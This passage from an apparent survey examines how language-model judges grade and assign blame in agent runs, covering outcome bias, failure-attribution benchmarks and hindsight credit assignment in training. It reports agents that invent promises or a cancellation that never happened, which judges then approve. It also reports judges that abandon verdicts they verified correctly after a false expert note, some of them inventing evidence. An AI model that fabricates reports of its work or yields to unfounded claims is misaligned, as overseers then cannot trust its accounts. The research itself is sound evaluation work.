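Agents can also do something wrong without changing the result. For example, a customer-service agent might refund the correct amount without first checking that the customer is eligible. The customer gets the same money and message as they would after a proper check.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk where it is known exactly which runs contain such faults. A scripted agent handled requests correctly, and a program then altered one step of a run. This gave 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones of six types. Four of the types left the agent's final reply unchanged.

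One judge, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, read only the customer's request and the final reply, so it couldn't detect faults that left the reply unchanged. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged correct runs just as often. For instance, it objected to 13 of 17 proper full-price refunds as well as most of the faulty ones.

Mohammadi therefore takes a judge's detection rate, which is the share of faulty runs it flags, and subtracts the share of matching correct runs it flags. He calls the difference paired discrimination, and it was zero for all four types. When the fault still left the customer with the right refund or escalation, the judge's detection rate was 45%, but its paired discrimination was only 4.8 percentage points. When the fault made this outcome wrong, the figures were 84% and 39.3 points. A developer who saw only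 the detection rates would greatly overestimate how well the judge tells faulty runs from correct ones.

The same model did far better when it received every step and was told to check each one, flagging all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. When it received every step but was told to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on those faults fell from 100 to 69 points. It still caught every refund issued without a check or for the wrong amount, but it flagged only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy. Asking a judge about the result can thus lead it to overlook faulty steps it was shown.

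The judge that checked each step still missed most of the invented promises and claims in the agent's final replies. There were 50 runs with such a reply, each using one of four wordings. The judge caught one wording in all 8 runs that used it, but caught the other three in only 1 of the 42 remaining runs. In one case, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the run, and the judge went through all six steps and approved the run.

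These results come from one small model at one simulated desk, and real agents probably make a different mix of mistakes from the ones Mohammadi planted. When he had a model handle 60 requests itself, a rule-based checker found faults in 13 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. However, the checker cannot detect two of the six types of mistake.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* tested AI systems on more realistic cases by replaying 300 patient cases in stages. At each stage a system had to recommend tests, treatment and next steps using only the evidence available by then. Three people with clinical training rated every decision in a sample of the runs, and senior physicians settled the largest disagreements. The study counted a decision as potentially harmful if following it could foreseeably have caused the patient moderate or severe harm. No patient's care depended on the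 systems.

The table covers only runs that ended in an acceptable final diagnosis.

| Source of the cases | Runs with a potentially harmful decision on the way | Runs with a clinically unacceptable decision on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 96 admissions to a Chinese cardiology department | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| 96 cardiology admissions in MIMIC-IV, a US database | 76.2% | 51.0% |
| 108 cases from ASCENT, a public benchmark | 39.6% | 24.3% |

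The estimates are uncertain (the interval for the 55.2% is 42.9% to 66.9%), and they depend on how many decisions each run contains. In the Chinese hospital's cases, roughly a quarter of all decisions were potentially harmful. If a run had four decisions before the final diagnosis and each independently had a one-in-four chance of being potentially harmful, 68% of runs would include at least one such decision. A high share of runs can therefore include a potentially harmful decision even when most individual decisions are safe.

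A judge that took a correct diagnosis as proof of good work would miss many potentially harmful decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of the hospital cases, but 35.2% of those successful runs included a potentially harmful decision. The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action, which is easy to overlook when the diagnosis is correct.

Everyone who rated the decisions in the audit knew the patient's final diagnosis, though not the evidence that arrived after each decision. Hindsight may therefore have made some decisions look worse than they were, and the audit had no group of raters who didn't know the diagnosis. In the study by Caplan and colleagues, knowing the patient's outcome had a large effect on the anesthesiologists' judgments.

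The researchers also had a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, rate the decisions. Its prompt included rules against hindsight bias, such as judging each decision by the evidence available at that stage and not penalizing a system for missing the diagnosis before the evidence supported it. The model still rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially harmful, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. The clinicians also knew the diagnosis, so that knowledge alone cannot explain the gap, although the model may have been worse at setting it aside. A comparison with a judge that never learned the diagnosis would help settle this.

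### When the reported result is false

Developers sometimes give a judge tools to run the code or query the database that the agent worked on. A judge that can check the result itself should have little reason to rely on someone else's account of it.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four such judges on runs from five sets of tasks, including software repair and database work. Automatic checks had established whether each run succeeded. Each judge first assessed a run three times without any hint, and the majority result counted as its verdict. It then judged the same run three more times with an added note that a domain expert had reviewed the run and was confident of the opposite result.

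When the judge's first verdict was correct, the note was false. These false notes overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and first scored the run 0.99. After reading a note that said an expert had found unmet requirements, it confirmed the 200 rows again but scored the run 0.70 and failed it.

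A judge can reasonably defer to an expert, who may have noticed something the judge missed, but in a case like this one the judge's own check should have carried more weight. Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models, one of which was also among the four judges, compare each overturned verdict with the judge's original run. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion, and then adopted the expert's verdict anyway. The two open models more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence for the new verdict.

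The Claude judges gave in somewhat more often in runs where they took more turns, while the open models gave in less often in such runs. The Claude judges may have investigated longest in the cases they found hardest, so this doesn't show that investigating caused the reversals. It does suggest that telling such a judge to look more carefully would not solve the problem.

A note stating that an error was present swayed Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model the researchers studied in most detail, far more than a note asking it to check for one. Confident wording and an expert source also strengthened the effect. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run changed about one correct verdict in ten. A note inserted in the middle of the trajectory had roughly half the effect of one in the judge's instructions, so an outcome disclosed by accident could also sway a judge.

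On four of the five sets of tasks, false notes of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false notes of success did. If the same holds for errors that occur in practice, an automatic test that wrongly reports a failure could do more damage than one that wrongly reports a success. But most of these experiments measured verdicts on whole runs, so they don't show how much a false result would change the grades of individual steps.

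The notes also helped the judge correct some mistakes. Each note contradicted the judge's earlier verdict, so it was true whenever that verdict was wrong. Sonnet 4.6 changed a wrong verdict to the right one after 30% of the true notes, and a right verdict to a wrong one after 18% of the false notes. Instructing it that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion cut the harmful changes to 5%, but also cut the useful corrections to 12%. Whether this instruction is worth adding depends on how often the judge is right on its own and how often the reported result is wrong.

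## Which step gets the blame in a failed run

A judge that reads a failed run must decide where it went wrong, and people who do this with a chain of events tend to pick the last one. *Temporal Order and the Perceived Mutability of Events* (Miller and Gunasegaram, 1990) asked participants about two players who each toss a coin and win a prize only if the coins match. The first tosses heads, the second tosses tails, and they win nothing. Most participants expected the second player to feel guiltier and the first to blame the second, although neither could control a coin. Miller and Gunasegaram suggested that people treat the earlier event as settled and more easily imagine the later one going differently.

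The two tosses contributed equally in one sense, because a different result on either would have won the prize. But only the second toss changed the chance of winning, which was 50% before anyone tossed, still 50% after the first toss, and zero after the second. Definitions of the guilty step in an agent's run differ in the same way. Under some, it is the earliest step that could have changed the result, and under others it is the step that made failure certain.

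### Where a failure shows and where it starts

In the earlier customer-number example, the failure starts at step 2, when the agent miscopies the number, but shows only at step 9, when tool A returns an error. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, call the visible problem the "final failure symptom" and use it only as a starting point for looking backwards.

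The cause is often harder to identify than in this example. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 15-step run in which three cooperating agents had to find the character missing from a short program. At step 8, the web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language's operators. At step 9, the coordinating agent carried on as if they were complete. At step 12, a third agent invented the missing definitions, and at step 15 the team answered "k" when the correct answer was a backtick.

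Wang and colleagues blame step 12 because the agents could still have noticed and filled the gap before then. They add that AgentErrorBench, another set of labelled failures, would typically mark the earlier slip. So one could blame step 8, step 12 or step 15 for this failure.

Errors also accumulate towards the end of a run. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs of software, computer-use and scientific tasks. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them followed from an earlier error of reasoning or planning. A language model sorted the mistakes into original and inherited ones, and a second model agreed with it only moderately, so the exact proportions are uncertain. Still, a judge that blames the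 part of a run with the most visible errors will probably pick a step that came after the original mistake.

### The decisive error step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed the definition that most later work uses. The decisive error step is the earliest step in a failed run whose correction would have turned the run into a success. Write Z(τ) = 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ^(i,t) be the run after someone replaces the action that agent i took at step t with a correct one. Then:

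- Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0, and Δ(i,t) = 0 otherwise.
- The decisive error is the pair (i,t) with Δ(i,t) = 1 and the smallest t.

In the example, either copying the number correctly at step 2 or looking it up again just before the call at step 9 would have saved the run. Both steps therefore pass the test, and the rule of taking the earliest one selects step 2.

Which step counts as decisive depends on what happens after the corrected step. Suppose an agent makes two unrelated mistakes, at steps 2 and 6, and either one alone would ruin the run. Zhang and colleagues also correct the actions that follow the corrected step, which makes step 2 decisive. Liao and colleagues let the run continue from the correction. If the agent then repeats its mistake at step 6, correcting either step alone doesn't save the run, so the run has no decisive error. In such cases, Wang and colleagues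 choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure the most.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the step to blame as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails. If an agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it two steps later, the checker is to blame, because the run was recoverable until then. The 2025 definition would normally select the invention, so a judge that names the checker would be two steps late. In the coin game, the first player is to blame under a rule that selects the earliest toss that could have changed the result, and the second player is to blame under a rule that selects the toss that made the loss certain.

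### Early tests of model judges

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When around their definition. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together on questions that require browsing, calculation or reading files. A program assembled the teams for 126 of these runs, which average about 9 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and average about 52 steps.

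Three experts spent 84 hours in total marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion. Nobody reran the runs with the corrections made, so the labels are expert opinions about what a correction would have achieved.

The researchers compared three ways of asking a model which step was to blame. In the first, the judge reads the whole record and names a step. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake. In the third, it repeatedly halves the record, each time keeping the half it thinks contains the mistake, until one step remains. The judge was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In one condition, it also received the correct answer to the question the agents had tried to solve.

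| Procedure | Short runs, with reference answer | Short runs, without | Long runs, with reference answer | Long runs, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Whole record at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

The figures are the share of runs in which the judge named the exact step the experts had marked. It was much better at naming the responsible agent, which it did in over half of the runs when it read the whole record at once.

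The random-guessing figure for the short runs looks too high. Wang and colleagues report that these runs have 5 to 10 steps and average 8.7. A guess that is equally likely to land on any step would be right at most about 13% of the time in such runs, so Zhang and colleagues must have used another procedure or counted steps differently. Compared with 13%, the judge that read the whole record at once did about as well as chance rather than worse.

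The reference answer improved accuracy in three of the six comparisons in the table, reduced it in two and made no difference in one, although Zhang and colleagues write that it helped in every case. For the long runs, each difference amounts to a single run out of 58. The comparisons also don't test the effect of disclosing the outcome, because asking which step caused a failure already reveals that the run failed. The reference answer adds only what the right result would have been.

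### Benchmarks and methods in 2026

Exact-step accuracy has risen a lot since then, but judges still miss the marked step in half or more of most sets of runs.

| Source | Failed runs | Judge | Exact step named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When | GPT-4o inside a multi-stage method, no reference answer | 50.0% of short runs, 32.8% of long runs |
| Wang and colleagues | Who&When | Best of six models inside a multi-stage method, with reference answer | 53.2% of short runs, 24.1% of long runs |
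| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant | An agent that can search the record and rerun parts of it | 33.3% with reference answer, 27.6% without |
| Rahman and colleagues | TRAVERSE | Best of six general-purpose models | 26.8% of software runs, 32.3% of computer-use runs |

Liao and colleagues' method starts at the final symptom of the failure and identifies which earlier steps supplied the information used there. It marks where an error entered, spread or disappeared, and also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. These searches produce at most four candidate steps, and the model then assesses whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. When the researchers had the model choose the candidates directly, accuracy on the long runs fell from 32.8% to 19.0%. Tracing an error forwards from its source therefore seems to help a judge avoid blaming the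 symptom.

Some of this progress may be specific to the benchmark. On the long runs, the method beat the next-best one by 3.45 points, or two runs out of 58. It also did worse with newer models than with GPT-4o, reaching 29.3% with Qwen3.5-397B and 24.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its instructions include rules for deciding whether the planner or the agent that carried out the plan is responsible, and these rules may suit this benchmark's labels and GPT-4o better than they suit other work.

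Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from three systems, including one that repairs software. Its records include everything each agent received, while Who&When contains only what the agents wrote. An agent acting as judge found the exact step at fault in 30% of runs with the full records, and in 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. Chen and colleagues also estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, nobody could reliably identify the step at fault from the agents' outputs alone. Judges that do badly on those cases may lack the evidence they need.

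The reference answer had a clearer effect in TraceElephant. Averaged over the three systems, all five methods tested did better with it, by 3.8 to 5.7 points. Knowing the right answer probably helps a judge recognise which fact in the record is wrong. Reading the record one step at a time, often the best approach in Who&When, was much worse here than reading it all at once (16.7% against 28.1% with the answer). TraceElephant's records are longer, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the later prompts became too long for the model.

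### Late, early or neither

These accuracy figures don't show whether judges blame the final steps, because a judge that always names the step just after the right one scores zero, and so does a judge that always names the step just before it. Testing for this requires a signed offset, the number of the step the judge named minus the number of the true step. The offset is positive when the judge blamed a step that came too late.

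Here are six failed runs of ten steps each, with invented answers from a judge.

| Run | True step | Judge's step | Signed offset | Chance that a random wrong guess is too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | +7 | 8/9 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | (right) |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | +4 | 7/9 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | +5 | 5/9 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | −2 | 4/9 |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | +2 | 2/9 |

The average offset is 16/6, or about +2.7, but not all of that is evidence that the judge is drawn to the end of the run. A judge that guessed at random would have an average offset of +1.0, because random guesses average step 5.5 and the true steps average 4.5. The last column of the table allows for this. A late mistake is hardly surprising when the true step is step 2, since eight of the nine wrong answers come after it, but only two of the nine do when the true step is step 8.

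The judge made five mistakes, and four of them were late. Random guessing would produce about 2.9 late mistakes out of five (the last column adds up to 26/9), and four or more about 26% of the time, so these six runs are too few to establish a bias. If the same pattern held over 60 runs, with 40 late mistakes out of 50, random guessing would produce that many less than once in a thousand tries.

This correction matters for real systems. Chen and colleagues found that failures in Magentic-One and the software-repair agent were concentrated in the early steps. On such runs, any judge that guesses poorly will tend to blame a step that comes after the real error, whether or not it favors later steps.

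Little published evidence shows whether judges tend to blame a step that is too early or too late. Zhang and colleagues report how often their judges came within a few steps of the right one, but count early and late answers alike. On the long runs, judges that read the whole record at once came within five steps 43% of the time. This is not much better than chance, since a random guess can land that close up to 34% of the time in a run of 32 steps, the median length of these records. Wang and colleagues define "bias" in the location of blame as the absolute distance between the chosen step and the right one, so their results don't show whether the judges chose too early or too late. In the case of the missing backtick, the first stage of their method, run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose step 9 instead of step 12, which is three steps too early, but this is only one run.

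Chen and colleagues found a hint that judges tend to blame late steps. In Magentic-One's runs, judges found the right step 8% of the time when it fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last third. Judges that usually blamed late steps would produce this pattern, but so would judges without that tendency if late failures left clearer traces, which is the explanation the researchers prefer. The other two systems showed no comparable trend.

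Only one study clearly reports blame being placed too late, and it concerns penalties in training rather than a judge's answers. In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark the decisive step in each of 300 failed runs of a household text game. They compared these steps with the ones penalized most by GiGPO, a training method that assigns credit by comparing runs that passed through the same situation. GiGPO's most penalized step usually came several steps after the marked one, and matched it exactly in only 21 runs. The researchers' own method, which penalizes steps that a model has diagnosed as errors and supported with a quotation from the record, matched it in 82.

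A late penalty could teach an agent to avoid the wrong action, but these offsets don't prove that GiGPO penalises late steps more than early ones. If the marked steps are mostly near the start, random penalties would also fall mostly after them. A model chose the marked steps after reading the whole failed run, so it may have blamed some symptoms instead of the original errors. In that case, the real offsets would be larger.

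The search procedure can also bias blame toward earlier or later steps. A judge that reads one step at a time and stops at the first apparent mistake will blame too early a step whenever it raises a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, it has an 81% chance of reaching a true error at step 5 without a false alarm (0.95⁴), but only a 23% chance of reaching one at step 30 (0.95²⁹). A judge that repeatedly halves the record can instead blame too late a step. In the ten-step run with the miscopied number, a judge drawn to the error message at step 9 will choose the second half and can never return to step 2. A tester should therefore measure the offset separately for each procedure.

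### Unlucky choices that pass the test

Even a judge that applies the definition of a decisive error perfectly can blame a sound choice. Suppose an agent can make only one call and chooses tool A, which works 90% of the time, over tool B, which works 60% of the time. A fails by chance, and B would have worked. Replacing A with B turns the failure into a success, so Δ = 1. If no earlier step qualifies, choosing A is the decisive error step, even though A was more likely to work.

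Zhang and colleagues describe the steps they test as mistakes, so a careful annotator could refuse to consider the choice of A. But their formula compares only the results of two runs and has no condition on what the agent knew. It tests whether a step contributed to the result, while the word "error" suggests that the choice was unsound.

As agents improve, a larger share of the choices that the test blames are sound. The agent that picks A in 90 of 100 runs has, on average, 9 failures with A and 4 with B. If the tools fail independently, B would have worked in 60% of A's failures, or 5.4, and A would have worked in 90% of B's failures, or 3.6. The test therefore labels an average of nine tool choices as decisive errors, but the 5.4 choices of A, or 60%, were sound. For an agent that picks each tool half the time, the share is only 3 out of 21, or 14%.

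Rerunning the agent doesn't remove the problem if one successful rerun counts as proof that the changed step caused the failure. An agent that calls A again from the same point will succeed 90% of the time, even though nothing has been corrected. A fairer test would compare success rates over many reruns. Here the agent would succeed in 90% of reruns with A and 60% with B, so switching to B makes things worse and the choice of A shouldn't be blamed for the failure.

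When the agent has only one call, Chen and colleagues' definition doesn't solve the problem either, because failure becomes certain at the step where A fails. If the agent could have tried again, their definition moves the blame to the point where the agent lost its last chance to recover, which is a better place to look.

Rahman and colleagues avoid the flaw by counting a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. The step must also be a decision that changes something, and it must lead the task away from any path that could still solve it. By this rule, an agent that read the log and chose A made no mistake. Their scheme also allows for runs that fail without any single mistake to blame. Two annotators applying the rule agreed fairly well on which step was the first mistake (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

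Steps can also be scored without a judge. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. If the later model is optimal for the objective it was trained on, the advantage of an action a in situation s is β × log(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)), where π(a|s) is the probability that the later model takes the action, π₀(a|s) is the probability that the earlier model takes it, and β is a positive constant from training. For example, if the earlier model picks tools A and B half the time each and the later one picks A 90% of the time, choosing A scores 0.59β and choosing B scores −1.61β.

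A failure after the call can't change these scores, because both probabilities depend only on what came before the call. On Who&When, this method located the error step almost as accurately as a system trained specifically for the task. Its weakness is that it assumes training found the best behaviour. If training gave the model a bad habit, steps that show the habit will score well.

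## How outcome-conditioned judgments distort learned credit

A judge's verdict on a step changes an agent's behaviour only when training turns it into credit. Most recent methods that do this build on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which runs the agent several times on the same task and compares the results. Every step of a run gets the same credit, which is the run's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six runs out of eight succeed, each step of a successful run gets +0.58 and each step of a failed run gets −1.73. The methods below add a second signal, obtained after the run ends, that differs from step to step.

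### Labels that follow the result

In *AgentEvolver*, a language model reads the task, the numbered steps and the run's final score, and labels every step GOOD or BAD. The rules in the model's prompt depend on the score.

| Final score | A step is GOOD if it | A step is BAD if it |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero | contributed positively to the solution | was irrelevant, neutral or harmful |
| Zero or below | corrected or mitigated an error | introduced an error, passed one on or failed to fix one |

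Suppose an agent reads the log, picks tool A (which works 90% of the time) over tool B (60%), and A fails by chance. The choice of A corrected no error, so it cannot be GOOD. If another agent picks B and B happens to work, the choice contributed to the solution and is graded GOOD. Even an unbiased judge that followed these rules exactly would grade the choice of tool entirely by its result.

Over many runs these labels still favour the right tool. With GOOD worth +1 and BAD worth −1, A averages 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 and B averages 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. But the labels are as noisy as the results they repeat, so it takes about 15 runs with each tool before the gap between the averages is twice its standard error.

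The way *AgentEvolver* combines the labels with the result can amplify this noise. It first standardizes the labels, using the mean and standard deviation of the runs' average labels. Then it computes:

- reward at step t = α × (standardized label), plus the standardized result if t is the last step
- credit at step t = the sum of the rewards from step t to the end

Here α is a weight that the developer chooses. If every label repeats the run's result, the credit at each step is GRPO's credit multiplied by 1 + α × (the number of steps left, including this one). With α = 0.1 and a run of 60 steps, the labels multiply the credit by 7 at the first step and by 1.1 at the last, even though they add no information about any step.

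A wrong score would also do more damage here than in GRPO, because a mistake about whether it is above zero would make the system apply the wrong rules to every step in the run. When a task has no built-in reward, the system can use another language-model judge to supply the score.

The labels can still carry useful information. In a successful run, the judge can mark wasted steps as BAD, and in a failed run it can recognise a step that fixed an earlier mistake. *AgentEvolver* reports better results than larger models on two tool-use benchmarks, AppWorld and BFCL-v3. But the system also generates its own training tasks and reuses lessons from earlier runs, so its overall results don't show how much the labels contributed.

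### Penalties from the agent's own review

*StraTA* uses a narrower question. The agent writes a short strategy before it starts, and when the run is over, the same model lists the steps that neither contributed to success nor followed the strategy. Each step's reward is then

R(step) = R(run) + R_length + R_format − κ × (1 if the model flagged the step, otherwise 0),

limited to the range −1 to 1. R(run) is at most 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the two middle terms penalize overlong or malformed output, and κ is 0.1. A flagged step therefore loses a tenth of what a success is worth.

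A step must fail both tests to be flagged, so this rule should protect some unlucky choices. If the strategy was to use the more reliable tool, calling A followed it, and the model should not flag the call, whatever the result. The strategy dates from before the result, so the result cannot change the standard the judge applies. But the rule also protects poor steps that follow a poor strategy.

The researchers tested the parts of the method separately on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives success rates.

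| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies only | 79.0% | 64.0% |
| With self-judgment | 81.9% | 66.7% |
| With a more varied choice of strategies | 87.9% | 64.6% |
| With both | 88.6% | 73.4% |

Self-judgment alone added about three points in each environment, and the ALFWorld gain is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Self-judgment added almost nine points in WebShop once the strategies were more varied. The full method, with a larger model, reached 93.1% in ALFWorld and 84.2% in WebShop, compared with 79.3% and 71.5% for GRPO.

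### Hindsight credit without a judge's opinion

Training can use a run's result to assess a step exactly, with a method that goes back to Harutyunyan and colleagues in 2019. They introduced the hindsight distribution, the probability that the agent took an action in a state, given what happened later. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* presents their version for the case in which the later event is a state that the agent reached. The same reasoning, by Bayes' rule, works with the run's final reward.

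Write π(a|s) for the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, Z for the final reward, and h(a|s,z) for the probability that it had taken a, given that the reward turned out to be z. Then:

1. By Bayes' rule, h(a|s,z) = π(a|s) × P(z|s,a) / P(z|s).
2. Rearranging gives π(a|s) / h(a|s,z) = P(z|s) / P(z|s,a).
3. Multiply that ratio by z and average over the runs that took a, in which z occurs with probability P(z|s,a). The P(z|s,a) terms cancel and leave the sum of P(z|s) × z, which is V(s), the agent's average reward from that state.
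4. The average of Z over the same runs is Q(s,a). Subtracting gives the advantage:

Q(s,a) − V(s) = E[(1 − π(a|s) / h(a|s,Z)) × Z], averaged over runs that took a.

Step 3 requires that every reward the agent might get from s is also possible after a. The two tools meet this condition, since either can succeed or fail.

If an agent picks each tool half the time, 45% of all runs are successes with A and 30% are successes with B, so 75% succeed overall. Given a success, the probability that the agent picked A is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6, and the probability that it picked B is 0.4. A's credit for each success is then 1 − 0.5/0.6 = +0.167, and B's is 1 − 0.5/0.4 = −0.25. Both get zero credit for failures because Z is 0.

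| Choice | Result | Reward minus average | Exact hindsight credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | Success | +0.25 | +0.167 |
| Tool A | Failure | −0.75 | 0 |
| Tool B | Success | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Tool B | Failure | −0.75 | 0 |
| Tool A | Average | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Tool B | Average | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Both methods give the true advantages on average, but they differ greatly on single runs. Exact hindsight credit penalizes B for succeeding, because B makes up a smaller share of successes than of the agent's choices. It doesn't penalize A for failing. Its standard deviation for A is 0.05, compared with 0.30 for the reward minus the average.

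The pattern is clearer if a failure earns −1 instead of 0. Only 20% of failures come from A, so A earns (1 − 0.5/0.2) × (−1) = +1.5 after a failure, and B earns −0.375. A, the sound choice, then always gets positive credit, and B, the unsound choice, always gets negative credit. The formula uses the result only as evidence about which choices tend to produce it, so conditioning on the result is not outcome bias as long as the probabilities are right.

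### A judge that expects whatever worked

The guarantee depends entirely on h. Suppose a model has to estimate h, and being told that the run succeeded biases it toward treating whatever the agent did as the natural route to success. It then assigns a probability of 0.7 to the action that preceded the success, whichever tool that was.

Each success now earns 1 − 0.5/0.7 = +0.286. A's average credit is 0.9 × 0.286 = +0.257, and B's is 0.6 × 0.286 = +0.171. B's credit has the wrong sign, and the gap between the tools shrinks from 0.30 to 0.086. The model's two estimates are also inconsistent, because the probabilities of A and B after a success should add up to 1, but 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4.

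The wrong sign may do less harm than it seems to. If training compares the two choices with each other, only the gap matters, so an agent that starts with an even choice will still move towards A, about 3.5 times as slowly. The larger problem comes later. Once the agent picks A 90% of the time, the same judge gives these credits:

- A earns 0.9 × (1 − 0.9/0.7) = −0.257.
- B earns 0.6 × (1 − 0.1/0.7) = +0.514.

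The true advantages at that point are +0.03 and −0.27, so the judge now pushes the agent back towards the worse tool. The two credits are equal when the agent picks A 54% of the time, and training would settle there. The agent would then succeed 76.2% of the time, compared with 75% at the start and a possible 90%. This assumes that the judge keeps answering 0.7 as the agent changes. A judge that noticed how often the agent picks A would do better.

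### How HCAPO estimates hindsight credit

HCAPO, the method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, asks a model for something like h. It puts the successful final state into the agent's own prompt at each earlier step and measures how probable the model finds the action that the agent took. The model writes no verdict, so this takes only about 8% of the training time. The calculation has four steps:

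1. The hindsight score of an action is exp(average log-probability of its tokens / 5). Dividing by 5 brings the scores closer together.
2. The ratio ρ is the action's score divided by the average score of all actions in the run, limited to between 0.8 and 1.2.
3. The action's estimated value is ρ × 0.95^(T − t) × R, where R is the run's reward, t is the step and T is the last step.
4. The credit is GRPO's credit plus ω times the standardized value, where ω is a weight set to 1.

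The second step departs from the theory, which divides h by π, the probability of the action without knowledge of the result. HCAPO's ratio therefore measures how predictable an action was compared with the rest of its run, rather than how much knowing that the run succeeded changes the action's probability.

| Step | Probability without knowing the result | Probability given success | True ratio | HCAPO's ratio |
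|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 1.02 |
| Call tool A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.94 |
| Submit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.04 |

The only step that made success more likely gets the lowest ratio because it was the hardest to predict. HCAPO then standardizes the values across runs, comparing steps with the same number. This removes the distortion if every run calls its tool at step 2 and submits at step 3. When runs differ in length, a tool call in one run may be compared with a submission in another.

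The third step also departs from the theory. In the theory, weighting rewards by h/π gives Q when averaged over all runs from a state, whichever action they took. HCAPO multiplies each run's own reward by the ratio for the action in that run. Even with perfect ratios, tool A would average 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 and tool B would average 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, while the true values are 0.90 and 0.60. The order is right, but the gap doubles because each tool's success rate enters the calculation twice.

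HCAPO also penalizes sound steps in unlucky runs. Since R is 0 in a failed run, every step there gets a value of 0, whatever its ratio. If all the ratios in the group of eight runs were 1 and we ignore the discount of 0.95, the second signal would equal GRPO's, and a sound choice of A in a failed run would get −1.73 from each. In successful runs, a "do-no-harm" rule sets any negative hindsight signal to zero. This protects sound steps from a poor estimate, but it also removes the penalty that exact hindsight credit gives to B after a lucky success.

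HCAPO still worked well in its experiments. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the success rate from GRPO's 77.6% to 91.4% in ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% in WebShop. With a smaller model, ALFWorld success rose from 72.8% at ω = 0 to 79.7% at 0.2, 84.4% at 0.5 and 87.0% at 1.

These results don't show that the hindsight ratios caused the gain. The ablation includes no version with every ratio set to 1, which would keep the second signal but remove the model's judgment. The discount factor could also explain part of the gain. At the first step, a successful six-step run is worth 0.95⁵ = 0.77 and a successful eight-step run 0.95⁷ = 0.70, so the discount alone favours shorter runs. HCAPO's agents finished WebShop tasks in about 5.8 steps, against 7.8 for GRPO, which the paper attributes to the hindsight signal suppressing redundant actions.

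It also reports that the share of redundant actions fell during training. It counts an action as redundant when its hindsight score, without the division by 5, is 0.9 or less. If an agent has two equally good ways to continue, it might give each a probability of 0.5, and both would count as redundant. The share could therefore have fallen partly because the model grew more confident.

### Stakes and final steps

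A judge can correctly identify which runs succeeded and still assign misleading credit if its definition of success ignores how much a result is worth. Suppose an agent can take a sure 4 points or a 60% chance of 10, which is worth 6 on average. If the agent chooses each option half the time, it averages 5 points, so the gamble's advantage is +1 and the sure option's is −1. A judge that counts any run that earns points as a success would give the gamble a 60% success rate and the sure option 100%. Measured against the 80% average, the gamble's credit is −0.2 and the sure option's is +0.2. Training on these credits would teach the agent to take the sure 4, which earns 2 points less per run on average than the gamble.

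Exact hindsight credit also fails here, though less badly. An agent that takes the sure 4 can never end with 10, which violates the condition in step 3 of the derivation. The formula gives the gamble 0.6 × (1 − 0.5/1) × 10 = +3 and the sure choice (1 − 0.5/1) × 4 = +2. It ranks the choices correctly, but the gap between them is half the correct size.

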